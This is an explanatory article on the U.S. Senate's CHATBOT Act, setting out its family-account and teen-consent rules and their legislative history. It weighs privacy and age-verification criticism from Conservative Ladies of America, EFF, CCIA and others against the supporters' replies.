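# Privacy and identity-verification criticism of the CHATBOT Act

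## What the CHATBOT Act would require and where it stands

The Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act (*CHATBOT Act*, S. 4407) is a U.S. Senate bill that would give parents control over how their children use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and John Curtis of Utah and Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California introduced it on 28 April 2026. Chatbot companies would have to set up parent-run "family accounts" for children under 13 and get a parent's consent before a teenager opens an account. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved an amended version on 5 August 2026, but the bill is not law.

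Most of the dispute over the bill concerns privacy. Critics, from conservative grassroots groups to civil liberties organisations, argue that it would push companies to check everyone's identity and keep searchable records of what minors type. Supporters respond that the bill does not require age checks, and that parents need oversight of a product that has harmed children.

The sponsors justify the bill in a one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, on the grounds that most American teenagers now report using chatbots and that some chatbots have allegedly encouraged self-harm, fostered emotional dependency or shown minors sexual material. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that backs the bill, posed as 13-year-olds and put 60 harmful prompts to ChatGPT (CCDH, 2026). Of the 1,200 responses, 53 per cent contained harmful content about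 suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. The researchers picked the prompts for their danger, so the figure measures how ChatGPT's safeguards held up under deliberate probing, not how often ordinary teenage use produces harmful content.

### Whom the introduced bill covers

The four senators filed the introduced bill in April, and most critics analysed that version. In August, the Commerce Committee adopted a replacement text, the committee substitute.

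As introduced, the bill applies to a "covered entity", meaning a public-facing website, online service or software application that provides an AI chatbot "as its primary function". It defines a chatbot as a system that accepts a user's input, converses, and produces unscripted replies that range beyond a narrow purpose. The definition therefore excludes customer-service bots, educational products that mainly teach a subject or skill, and tools for technical assistance, a company's internal research or analysing source material.

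The introduced bill clearly covers stand-alone chatbot apps. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant inside a social network, because the network's owner could argue that people mainly use the network for something else.

A company's duties begin only when it knows, or the circumstances fairly imply, that a person is a child (under 13) or a teen (13 to 17). Under Section 7, the bill does not require companies to verify ages or to collect age data they do not already collect. The main dispute is whether a company could safely operate without doing either.

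### A 10-year-old and a 15-year-old

Under section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* as introduced, a company that knows a user is a child, such as a 10-year-old, would have to keep the child from using its chatbot until the child has a family account. Before anyone creates that account, the company would have to give the child's parent a clear explanation of every control. Each control would start at its most protective setting, and the parent could then adjust it.

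A family account lets the parent:

- cap the time the minor spends with the chatbot
- turn off rewards such as badges, push notifications, purchases, and messages that the chatbot sends unprompted
- require a label, at intervals the parent chooses, disclosing that the chatbot is AI and not a person
- decide how long the chatbot may draw on earlier inputs and personal data before the company deletes them from its memory
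- read a full record of the minor's conversations and activity, with tools for analysing it "at scale"
- receive an alert when the minor tries to get round a control

The company must also offer several preset tiers for the memory setting, each with a different balance between protection and usefulness. The sponsors are worried here about "chatbot drift", a chatbot's tendency to stray from its rules of behaviour over a long conversation.

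Read literally, section 3 requires the company to make the child "create and maintain" the family account. Only the list of parental powers in section 5 shows that an adult must be involved. The sponsors say in their summary that the bill requires verifiable parental consent before any minor can create an account, but the consent clause in the introduced bill covers only teens.

That clause applies to a 15-year-old boy when he tries to create an account. If the company knows he is a teen, it must notify a parent directly and obtain verifiable parental consent, which means consent by a method reasonably designed to show that the person agreeing is the parent. When it asks for consent, it must also offer the parent a family account. The boy can't have an account if the parent refuses consent or never replies. If the parent accepts the family account, they get the same controls as the parent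 of the 10-year-old, including the conversation record.

If the boy's parent consents and does nothing more, as many parents might, the company has to lock his settings at the most protective level. He cannot loosen them, and his parent can do so only by opening a family account, which also lets the parent read his conversations.

The lock covers less than the sponsors' summary suggests. It applies only to the settings in section 5(a)(1), which cover time, rewards, notifications, purchases, unprompted messages and the AI label. The memory limit and the conversation record are in separate paragraphs, so a teen with consent but no family account would have neither a locked memory limit nor a parent with a statutory right to read the chats. It is also unclear how strict the locked settings would be. For time, the bill sets no number of minutes, and the most protective limit is presumably the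 shortest one the company chooses to offer.

Parents can later revoke their consent, and the company must then suspend, delete or otherwise disable the account. The duties in section 4 begin when a teen creates an account or profile, so they don't cover a 15-year-old who uses a chatbot without signing in. Section 3 is stricter for children because it governs access itself.

The bill would also apply to minors who already have accounts. On the day it took effect, companies would have to close the account of any user they know to be a child without a family account or a teen without parental consent, and delete the associated personal data. Section 6 would bar companies from using known minors' personal data for targeted advertising, though they could still choose advertisements based on a minor's age alone.

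### The older law behind it

Much of this framework comes from COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. COPPA requires online services to notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to general-audience services that have actual knowledge that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

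The introduced bill borrows COPPA's definitions of personal information and verifiable parental consent. Under its safe harbour, a company that meets COPPA's standard of "reasonable efforts" to notify a parent and obtain consent counts as complying with the teen rules. But the bill would extend parental consent up to age 18, and section 4 would require it for a teen to have an account at all, rather than for the collection of a child's data, as under COPPA.

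COPPA also fills part of the gap in section 3, because the bill leaves it in force. A chatbot company that actually knows it has a 10-year-old user already needs a parent's consent to collect her data. But if a general-audience company has only implied knowledge of her age, the introduced bill would require a family account, while COPPA might not require a parent's consent.

### Who would enforce it

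The FTC would enforce the entire bill as introduced. A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which would let the agency seek civil penalties.

State attorneys general could sue in federal court over violations of sections 3 and 4, which cover family accounts and teen consent. They could ask for an injunction, damages or restitution on behalf of their residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and could not bring a separate suit against a company while the FTC was suing it over the same violation. The bill does not give families their own right to sue.

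State powers go somewhat further than the section numbers suggest. Section 3 requires a family account "that meets the requirements described in section 5", so a state could probably challenge defective parental controls under section 3. It could not use section 3 to enforce the advertising ban in section 6 or the limits in section 7 on how companies use and keep data collected to comply with the bill. Only the FTC could enforce the section 7 limits, which is a weakness for anyone worried about what happens to a parent's or teen's proof of age.

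Companies would have one year from enactment to prepare. The bill as introduced would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still give children greater protection.

It also orders two studies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report within two years of the effective date on how many parents adopt family accounts, how well companies comply and whether the controls work. The National Science Foundation would study how chatbots affect minors' relationships and social needs. Its findings are due one year after enactment, even though it has two years to conduct the study.

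### From introduction to the committee vote

The bill began with broad support. *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, the Senate Commerce Committee's release announcing it, named 23 groups in favour, including the American Federation of Teachers, the America First Policy Institute and Encode AI. By August the committee listed only 18, and the Abundance Institute and the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention were among those missing. The committee gave no reason for the change, and the shorter list does not prove that any group withdrew its support.

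On 5 August 2026 the committee held a markup, the session at which members amend bills and vote on them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records that members agreed to the CHATBOT Act by voice vote, as amended by a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis and by two further amendments, "Kim 1" and "Kim 2", from Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The committee's second release, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, claimed "unanimous support", while Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the bill cleared the committee without recorded objection. Broadband Breakfast's wording is safer because members call out their votes in a voice vote and nobody tallies them.

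A substitute replaces the entire text of a bill, so any clause of the introduced version may have been changed or dropped. The committee's releases summarise the new text without reproducing it, and they identify the Kim amendments only by name and number. A clause-by-clause reading therefore has to rely on the introduced bill.

Those descriptions suggest that the bill's basic structure is intact. In his prepared remarks, Cruz still described family accounts, parental consent for teens and protective settings by default. He also listed duties that the introduced bill lacks. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from presenting obscene material to minors or "facilitating suicidal ideation". They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor has a family account, notify the parent.

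The committee's accounts of the suicide duty do not match, and only the adopted wording can show which is right. Cruz referred to facilitating suicidal thoughts, but the committee's second release describes a much narrower duty to prevent chatbots from "materially assisting suicide". A chatbot that dwells on a teenager's despair without offering any method might breach the duty as Cruz described it but comply with the one in the release.

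The crisis duties also change the privacy argument. Under the introduced bill, parents receive alerts about attempts to get round the controls. To refer a suicidal teenager to help and notify a parent, a company has to recognise the danger in what the teenager writes, which in practice probably means analysing the conversation automatically.

The other large change affects which products the bill covers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) wrote to the committee on 3 August that recent revisions had removed the "primary function" limitation. It said AI assistants that are one feature among many on a broader platform "may now be swept into the legislation". CCIA opposes the bill, and its members include Google, Meta and Amazon, which run such platforms. Still, it would gain little by misdescribing a draft to the committee responsible for it. The committee adopted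 the substitute "as modified" two days after the letter, so the adopted text may differ from the draft CCIA described.

If the phrase is gone, the bill would apply well beyond dedicated chatbot apps. Social networks and other large platforms with a built-in assistant could face the same questions about users' ages and the same duty to let parents read a minor's chats.

CCIA also objected that the draft still relied on implied knowledge of a user's age, despite its stated intent not to require age checks. The revisions seem not to have changed the April text on this point, which is central to the privacy criticism. CCIA also complained that the bills now expressly set a federal minimum that states can add to, but the introduced bill already allowed states to go further.

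### What would have to happen next

As of August, the last action recorded by the bill tracker Modern Action was the committee's order to report the bill favourably with a substitute. On 28 August, CCDH listed the bill as awaiting a full Senate vote. No committee report, floor vote or other later step appears in news coverage from September to early December 2026.

The House of Representatives must pass the same text as the Senate before S. 4407 can go to the president, but CCDH could not identify anyone leading the bill there. PolicySoup's *CHATBOT Act* page lists H.R. 7985, a House bill with the same short title that a Democrat introduced on 18 March 2026, six weeks before the Senate bill. Apart from the name, there is no sign that it is a companion bill, meaning a matching bill in the other chamber.

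The House has instead passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. It combines a revised Kids Online Safety Act with several other internet bills, as McKinney explained in *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7757* (2026) also includes an update of COPPA and a section on safe chatbot use for minors. Stanciuc reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) that the House approved the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, without the "duty of care" that senators call essential, which would legally oblige platforms to prevent harm to minors.

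That omission matters to the CHATBOT Act because the two chambers may negotiate over children's online safety as a whole. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reported that Cruz planned to seek passage on the Senate floor while continuing negotiations with the House. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the lead Republican on the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, said at the markup that the Senate would not accept the "toothless" House version. Her bill also shows that committee approval does not guarantee enactment, since an earlier version passed the full Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and then stalled in the House.

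The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. The sponsors could reintroduce the CHATBOT Act in the next Congress, but it would have a new number and start over in committee. They would also have to choose between the April and August texts.

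## The Conservative Ladies of America critique

Conservative Ladies of America, an activist group founded by Julie Barrett, is among the bill's opponents on the right. In its listing on Reletter, a newsletter directory, the group describes its members as "freethinking, politically unaffiliated ladies" with a focus on conservative policy. The posts listed there are mostly about gun laws and schools in Washington state, where Barrett also runs a sister group. Barrett covers the news from a Christian point of view on her podcast, *Womansplaining with Julie Barrett*, which began in 2021.

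Online safety bills have become one of her main causes. She recently formed a coalition called Protecting Kids Online. It aims to protect children's privacy from "government Digital ID mandates and data farming legislation", according to its mission statement, which is reproduced in *Privacy, Child Safety, and Legislation*, a newsletter post about an interview with her. In this debate, a digital ID is an electronic credential that ties what people do online to their legal identity.

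Conservative Ladies of America reportedly argues that the CHATBOT Act would build a federal identity and surveillance architecture. That wording is a paraphrase, because searches did not find the group's original text on the bill. Barrett's recorded arguments are about a related bill, and some apply to the CHATBOT Act better than others.

### What Barrett has argued

Barrett set out her case at length in a 2025 episode of The Todd Herman Show, a conservative podcast, before S. 4407 existed. She was discussing the App Store Accountability Act, a model law that requires a parent's permission before a child downloads an app. Texas, Louisiana and Utah had passed versions that year, and Republicans had introduced one in Congress.

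Barrett called the law a government mandate rather than a tool for parents. An app store has to verify that the adult giving permission is the child's parent, and she said this would require both parent and child to identify themselves. She saw no limit on the forms of identification, which could include biometrics, government documents or Social Security numbers. On her reading, companies could not sell the data but could store and share it. She also thought the law would teach children that they must give up their identity whenever they want something.

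Herman, the host, made the strongest claims in the episode, including that companies were "building a database of who we are". But Barrett agreed when Herman suggested the law was a precursor to something larger, and she called it a gateway to digital ID.

Applied to the CHATBOT Act, the charge contains four claims: users must identify themselves, companies must link parent to child, companies must record conversations, and the whole system is federal. The introduced bill supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

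Whether users must identify themselves depends on whether the implied-knowledge standard would push companies to check ages despite the disclaimer in section 7. *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, treats that outcome as settled and warns that adults would have to surrender identifying information to prove they are not minors. No clause of the introduced bill requires that. Reason is predicting how companies would behave, but its wording makes the prediction sound like a requirement in the bill.

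Barrett's point about linking parent and child is stronger, because a company cannot obtain a parent's consent for a teenager without some way of connecting the two. Her complaint about unlimited forms of identification applies less well. Under section 4(c) of the introduced bill, as the U.S. Senate published it, the consent rules do not require a teen or parent to produce government-issued identification, though the clause does not stop a company from asking for it.

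The app-store law, as Barrett described it, has no equivalent of the CHATBOT Act's conversation record. One of her complaints was that the law stopped at the download, so parents would feel safer after giving permission even though nothing inside the app had changed. The CHATBOT Act addresses that complaint by regulating the chatbot itself, partly through the surveillance her group objects to. The claim that companies must record conversations is accurate for family accounts, but not for every teenager's account.

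### Whether the system would be federal

The introduced bill's duties and enforcement clauses would not create a government database, a federal identity number or a credential reusable across services. Each company would hold its own users' proof of parenthood and conversations, and would not have to file them with the FTC. The additions Cruz listed for the August committee substitute would not set up a government register either, although only the adopted wording could confirm this.

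Section 7 of the introduced bill also restricts the use of personal data that a company or its contractor "voluntarily collects" in order to comply. They may use the data only for compliance and keep it no longer than compliance requires. Because of the word "voluntarily", a company could argue that these limits do not cover information it must collect to obtain a parent's consent, which section 4 makes compulsory. Even then, the data would stay with private companies.

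The requirement can still fairly be called "federal" because Congress would make chatbot companies across the country build the family accounts and the conversation record, and a federal agency would enforce this.

Other critics make this narrower point. Reason objects that the bill prescribes a particular design instead of setting a standard for results. EFF, the digital rights group, argued on 31 July that the bill effectively requires companies to build "the same monitoring architecture" for users of very different ages. EFF also describes the record as centralised, which is true within each company, but the bill would not combine the companies' records or let anyone search them all at once.

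In this narrower sense, COPPA is also a federal identity system, and it has not led to a federal identity register in more than 25 years. The CHATBOT Act would greatly expand that system, but private companies would still run it under government orders.

The stronger charge would need provisions that the introduced bill lacks, such as a duty to send identity data to an agency, a single identifier that every company had to use, or a standing right for officials to search the records. An ordinary legal demand for one user's stored chats is a separate risk that exists wherever a company keeps them.

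The FTC would have some influence, through its COPPA rules, over which kinds of proof companies accept from parents, but this is very different from issuing an ID.

Barrett's word "gateway" suggests a more careful version of the charge: the bill doesn't create a government ID but puts the parts in place for one. *Privacy, Child Safety, and Legislation*, for which Barrett was interviewed, compares age-verification laws to ordering all the parts of a car, having a mechanic assemble half of it, and then denying that anyone is building a car.

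Barrett's own evidence came from Utah, where lawmakers had passed the app-store law and a form of digital driving licence, and were proposing to expand digital ID in 2026. But a legislature that favours digital ID might have proposed this anyway, and Barrett did not show that the new proposal relied on anything built under the app-store law.

The argument about the CHATBOT Act is missing the same step. It does not explain how consent records held by separate chatbot companies would become a general credential despite the limits in section 7. The worry has some basis, because a later Congress could remove those limits, but it is mainly about what that Congress would do.

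### Conservatives on both sides

Barrett's group is at odds with much of the organised right over the bill. *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*, from the Office of Senator John Curtis, lists supporters including the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, and American Principles Project, a socially conservative campaign group. It also lists Citizens for Renewing America and the legislative arm of Concerned Women for America, an evangelical women's organisation.

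The app-store law had caused the same split a year earlier. Barrett told Herman that the Heritage Foundation, Moms for Liberty and the Family Policy Alliance were promoting the law, and asked why people who call themselves Republicans or conservatives were "the ones ushering it in".

Both camps appeal to parental rights, but supporters of the bill want to protect those rights from technology companies. When the Senate Commerce Committee announced the bill, Cruz said that chatbots had left many parents "in the dark" and that Congress could "put parents back in control". In endorsements published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Penny Nance, who heads Concerned Women for America's legislative arm, thanked Cruz for solutions that put families first. In remarks published by the Office of Senator John Curtis after the August vote, Curtis, a father of six, said the digital world changes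 faster than parents can follow. Supporters argue that parents' authority over what a chatbot does with their children means little if they cannot see or adjust it, and that a law can give them the means to exercise that authority.

Barrett wants to protect the same rights from government, and from companies acting on its orders. In a post about Florida's parental rights bill, which Reletter's *Julie Barrett* excerpts, she says her own conflict with government interference in her parenting began in 2012. Herman made the practical argument on the podcast that parents can already refuse to let a child have an app or a phone. If so, a law that makes parents prove their identity before consenting adds an obligation while giving them little new power.

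The introduced bill partly supports both sides, because it would give parents power over the companies but would not let them opt out of the arrangement. A mother could not choose an ordinary chatbot account for her 10-year-old, even if she would rather sit beside the child than have a company keep a record for her to read. The parent of a 15-year-old could not have the company treat the teenager as an adult. Within a family account, though, the parent would decide how strict almost every control should be.

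The GUARD Act, a rival bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would take far more of the decision away from parents by requiring companies to verify ages and barring minors from AI companions. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* claims that the verification mandate "builds a national identity database of every chatbot user" and replaces parents' judgement with Congress's. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, presented Cruz's bill as an alternative that does not require age verification. Conservatives who want some regulation but dislike identity checks therefore have a reason to prefer Cruz's bill.

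That cannot explain why American Principles Project supports the bill, because the group wants more age verification. *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year* (Schweppe, 2026) lists the group's top priorities as the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography sites check every user's age, and the App Store Accountability Act, which Barrett had attacked. The group and Barrett disagree about whether identity checks are dangerous.

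Free-market groups also object on competition grounds. In September 2025, the R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act*, opposed an earlier chatbot bill partly because small companies often cannot afford compliance costs that large ones can. The same reasoning would apply to family accounts, which a start-up would have to build and maintain alongside its chatbot.

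No direct reply to Barrett from the CHATBOT Act's supporters was found. The closest is American Principles Project's *Don't Fall for Big Tech's Latest Fake Talking Point About "Digital ID"*, a briefing that defends the SCREEN Act and the app-store bill without mentioning Barrett or the CHATBOT Act. The group argues that government's only role would be to enforce those laws, and that it would neither handle anyone's proof of identity nor track what people do online. The group calls an age check "an age checkpoint, not an ID database" and compares it to a bouncer at a bar.

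The point about enforcement also applies to the CHATBOT Act as introduced, but the bouncer comparison does not, because bouncers don't record customers' conversations and share them with their parents. American Principles Project also argues that the app-store bill bans retaining identity data, while Barrett said it had no such ban. Even if it does, a ban on keeping identity documents would not address an objection to keeping conversations.

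Each side also accuses the other of helping the technology industry. American Principles Project blames the talk of digital ID on paid Big Tech lobbyists. The industry does use the identity argument. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, attacked the CHATBOT Act as an identity mandate in an April report carried by ArcaMax. But the briefing offers no evidence about grassroots critics such as Barrett, who distrusts the same companies. She told Herman that the companies opposed the app-store law because they had already built their own identity systems.

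American Principles Project can at least claim public support. In a February 2026 poll it conducted with the firm Cygnal, 83 per cent of adults supported making app stores verify ages so that minors could not download apps without parental consent. The question, as the group reports it, mentions the benefit but not what people would have to hand over, which is what Barrett objects to.

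## How a company would be held to know a user's age

Suppose an 11-year-old girl signs up for a chatbot with a birth date that makes her 19. Over the next few weeks, she asks for help with sixth-grade fractions, complains about her school bus and writes that she will turn 12 in June. Nobody at the company reads the messages. Under the introduced bill, if the company "knows" she is a child, it must keep her off the chatbot until she has a family account. Its liability therefore depends on what "knows" means.

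### The definition of "know"

Section 2(6) of the bill as introduced covers both actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A company would have actual knowledge if, for example, a user's mother emailed it to report her daughter's age. It would have implied knowledge if the facts it had pointed clearly enough to the girl's age, even if no employee had worked it out.

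Section 7(a) requires the FTC and state attorneys general to rely on "competent and reliable evidence" and weigh all the circumstances of a case, including whether "a reasonable and prudent person" would have known the user's age. The girl's remark about her birthday would be strong evidence, but her asking about fractions would be weak evidence on its own, because parents and teachers also ask about sixth-grade homework.

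Some of this wording helps companies. The test is what a reasonable person would have known in the circumstances, which is less demanding than what an investigation could have uncovered. CCIA worries that regulators could stretch implied knowledge to include "aggregate information about a service's user base", such as a survey showing that a tenth of users are under 18. But the test also concerns "an individual", so a survey that doesn't identify any particular user as a minor should not be enough by itself. A regulator could still cite the survey as one of the circumstances that gave the company reason to take individual signs seriously.

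The bill does not list which signs would be enough to show that a company knew a user's age, or specify whether a company must search stored conversations that no employee reads. Chatbot companies already scan messages for other purposes. In a lawsuit described in Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content in real time. The alleged flags did not concern his age, but a company whose software sorts messages this closely would struggle to argue that it could not have noticed a user stating her age.

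A company's duties also depend on when it learns a user's age. The duty towards children in section 3 governs access, so something a child types in her second month of use can trigger it. For teens, section 4 requires notice and consent before the account exists. If a 15-year-old signs up after the law takes effect and mentions his age only later, the introduced text does not clearly require the company to ask his parent at that point. A regulator would probably argue that it does. On the literal reading, though, the consent rule would seldom apply to a teenager who lies about his age, because a company knows least about people when they sign up.

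### What the disclaimers rule out

Supporters rely on the two disclaimers in Section 7(b). The bill does not require a company to "implement an age gating or age verification functionality", or to collect any data about age that it "is not already collecting in the normal course of business".

The disclaimers expressly apply to the knowledge test in section 7(a), which makes them stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. The FTC therefore has to base its case on information the company already had. Otherwise, it could argue that a reasonable and prudent company would have asked the girl for proof of age, and fault the company for not doing so.

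A company that asks for birth dates in the normal course of business cannot disregard the answers. It also cannot be sure that a false answer protects it when other evidence suggests a different age. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* raised this problem for products that depend on self-reported age, and suggested that vendors may need clearer records of how their systems detect signs of age.

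The bill also gives companies no safe harbour for their judgements about age. Its "reasonable efforts" protection covers contacting parents and obtaining their consent. A company that followed up every sign it noticed that a user was a minor could still face a claim that it had missed one.

Neither disclaimer stops a company from checking ages voluntarily, and section 7(c) anticipates that some will collect data in order to comply.

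Without the adopted wording of the committee substitute, it is unclear whether section 7 survived unchanged, but the definition of "know" probably did. CCIA was still objecting to implied knowledge two days before the vote, and the phrase also appears in a substitute for the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), Senator Ed Markey's bill on how chatbots use minors' data, which the committee approved the same day.

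### From liability to age checks

Most critics accept that the bill does not order anyone to check ages. Their argument is about incentives:

1. A company's duties depend on whether it knows that a user is a minor.
2. It can be liable for a minor whose age it did not actually know.
3. The bill does not specify which signs of age are enough.
4. The penalty for missing a minor is high.
5. Checking ages is the only reliable way to remove the risk.

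They conclude that a cautious company will check everyone, adults included.

Writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) expects companies to adopt stricter age checks because they could be liable without actual knowledge of a user's age. They would either ask for government identification or estimate ages from facial scans and other signals. In its letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), EFF argues that if services have to identify teenagers reliably, adults will have to prove that they are not teenagers.

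Reason Foundation focuses more on the vagueness of the standard and on penalties "exceeding $50,000 per violation". CCIA makes the strongest claim, that businesses "cannot reliably mitigate liability" without verifying ages. Its members would have to pay for any checks, so it has an interest in describing the burden as unavoidable. EFF, which has no such stake, predicts much the same.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wrote to the committee on 4 August. According to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach*, CDT argued that the bill encourages age verification "through a constructive knowledge standard", another name for implied knowledge, without enough protection for privacy or access to lawful speech. It also pointed out that users mistaken for minors would have no way to contest the decision. Such an adult would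 probably have to prove their age to get the account back, in which case even a company that acted only on individual signs would check some users' ages.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Online Safety Bills Need Work to Protect Privacy, Reduce Compliance Burdens* (2026) concedes that the bill's text does not require government ID, but predicts that fear of penalties will leave companies "with no other choice". It adds little independent support, since its description of the bill matches Reason's almost word for word. It also applies that description to Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, whose safeguards do not include family accounts.

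### The supporters' reply

The Senate Commerce Committee's releases on the August vote do not address this argument, so the reply has to be based on the bill's text and what is known of the committee's aims.

Committee staff reportedly wanted a bill that would survive a First Amendment challenge. Making every adult prove their age before using a chatbot burdens adults' access to lawful speech. A law can avoid that burden, at least on paper, by applying only when a company knows it is dealing with a minor. On this view, section 7(b) is central to the bill's design because it lets the government defend the family-account rules without also having to defend a universal age check.

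The choice seems to reflect legal caution more than opposition to age checks. In his prepared remarks at the markup, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz praised the SCREEN Act, a bill that would require pornography sites to check users' ages, and noted that the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law.

Supporters can also contrast Cruz's bill with the GUARD Act, which explicitly mandates age verification. As amended, the GUARD Act would require providers of companion chatbots to verify users' ages, Roll Call reported. Providers could use government identification, other documented identification, or similar information that the user had given to a bank, an app store or the maker of a device's operating system. Cruz's bill would require family accounts only for users whom platforms "otherwise know are minors". CDT accepts that Cruz's bill is less restrictive.

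The comparison helps supporters less when it includes the products each bill covers. The GUARD Act text that senators struck covered anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to people in the United States, according to the version the U.S. Congress published. The amended version focuses on "AI companions" that simulate emotional or personal relationships, according to EFF. The CHATBOT Act covers general-purpose chatbots, which many more people use. If the critics are right about incentives, the CHATBOT Act could lead to more age checks than the GUARD Act, even though only the GUARD Act mandates them.

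The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls to bans and sweeping age limits. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) called Cruz's bill flawed but said it "rightfully emphasizes parents' role".

It is unclear whether the disclaimers would satisfy a court. NetChoice's *CHATBOTS Shouldn’t Be Legislative Vehicles for Government Censorship* likens the bill to identity mandates that the group has successfully challenged in court, although no clause of the introduced text requires an "ID gate". CDT's constitutional objection is that Congress can burden speech even without an explicit mandate, by making age checks the prudent choice.

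### What each choice might cost

Whether age checks are the prudent choice depends partly on numbers that nobody has yet. A rough example shows which ones matter. Its $50,000 penalty is Reason's figure rounded down, and all its other numbers are invented for illustration.

A hypothetical chatbot company has one million accounts when the law takes effect. That day, it must close the accounts of users it knows are minors if they lack a family account or parental consent. Its users include 50,000 minors, of whom 10,000 have left clear signs of their age, 2,000 have left ambiguous signs, and the rest have left none. The company can ignore the signs, act only on the clear ones, or check every user's age.

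If a company ignores the signs of a user's age, it faces a 5 per cent chance of a penalty for the 10,000 clear cases and a 1 per cent chance for the 2,000 ambiguous ones. If it acts on the clear signs, it spends $5 per flagged user on contacting parents, and half of those users leave, costing it $20 each in revenue. It still carries the risk from the ambiguous cases.

Checking everyone costs $1 per account. One adult in 20 leaves rather than comply. The company must then contact the parents of all 50,000 minors, and it again loses half of those minors. For simplicity, the example assumes that the checks remove all legal risk.

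| Company's choice | Expected cost if the penalty is $50,000 per minor | Expected cost if the penalty is $500 per minor |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signs | $26 million | $260,000 |
| Act on the clear signs | $1.15 million | $160,000 |
| Check everyone | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

Acting on the clear signs is cheapest in both columns, but in the first, a small rise in the chance of a penalty for the ambiguous cases, from 1 per cent to just over 2.5 per cent, would make checking everyone cheaper. A lawyer could not confidently tell a client whether its risk was above or below that level, which is why the vagueness of the standard matters so much to the critics' case. At $500 per minor, checking everyone would cost more even if a penalty for the ambiguous cases were certain.

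The likely size of a penalty is therefore crucial, and $50,000 is closer to the maximum than to a typical penalty. The Federal Trade Commission Act directs courts to consider a company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. However, the introduced bill does not specify how to count violations, and under the same Act each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. State attorneys general could also seek damages, and a company may fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

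### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The critics' strongest argument is that companies would have to sort their users by age. Under some privacy laws, a company can avoid this by protecting everyone equally. For example, it could comply with most of Markey's substitute by ending advertising, profiling and training on personal data for all its chatbot users. EFF recommends this approach because it requires no information about age. The CHATBOT Act does not allow it, because a company cannot ask adults to get a parent's consent. The company could switch off badges and notifications for everyone, but it would still have to decide who needs a family account.

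This difference may explain why CDT supports Markey's bill, even though both bills define knowledge the same way. CDT asked senators to calibrate the standard in Markey's bill further, but did not treat it as a reason to reject the bill. Implied knowledge puts much more pressure on a company when a wrong guess can lock someone out of a service than when it only gives an adult extra privacy.

The claim that only universal checks remove the risk is much weaker. A company could respond to clear signs that a user is a minor, keep a record of its decisions and accept some remaining legal risk, as companies do under many other laws. Universal checks also create legal duties, because the company would then actually know about minors it had no reason to suspect were underage, and each of them would need a parent's involvement. This gives a company that wants to keep its teenage users a reason not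 to check ages too closely.

Companies could also exclude minors. Children under 13 may not use ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, according to EFF, and Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults. EFF attributes the many under-13 bans across the internet to the difficulty of complying with COPPA. This suggests that companies may respond to a parental-consent law by adding a rule to their terms of service instead of checking identity. But a ban combined with a self-declared birth date would protect a company less under the CHATBOT Act than under COPPA's actual-knowledge standard. The company in the opening example could not rely on its ban under the CHATBOT Act if the girl had plainly revealed her age.

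There is less direct experience with applying implied knowledge to age. The Kids Online Safety Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act use the phrase, but neither is law. Since 1975, the Federal Trade Commission Act has allowed civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule only if the company had actual or fairly implied knowledge that its conduct was unlawful. Courts and the FTC are therefore used to the phrase, which weakens the argument that it is too vague to apply. But they have used it to decide whether a company should have known the law, which is different from deciding whether it should have known that one of a million customers was 12.

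The evidence suggests that some companies would check every user's age, but fewer than critics predict. Companies with large legal budgets, many young users or an existing age-check system would be the most likely to do so. Others would rely on whatever signs of age they see and ask for proof only when in doubt.

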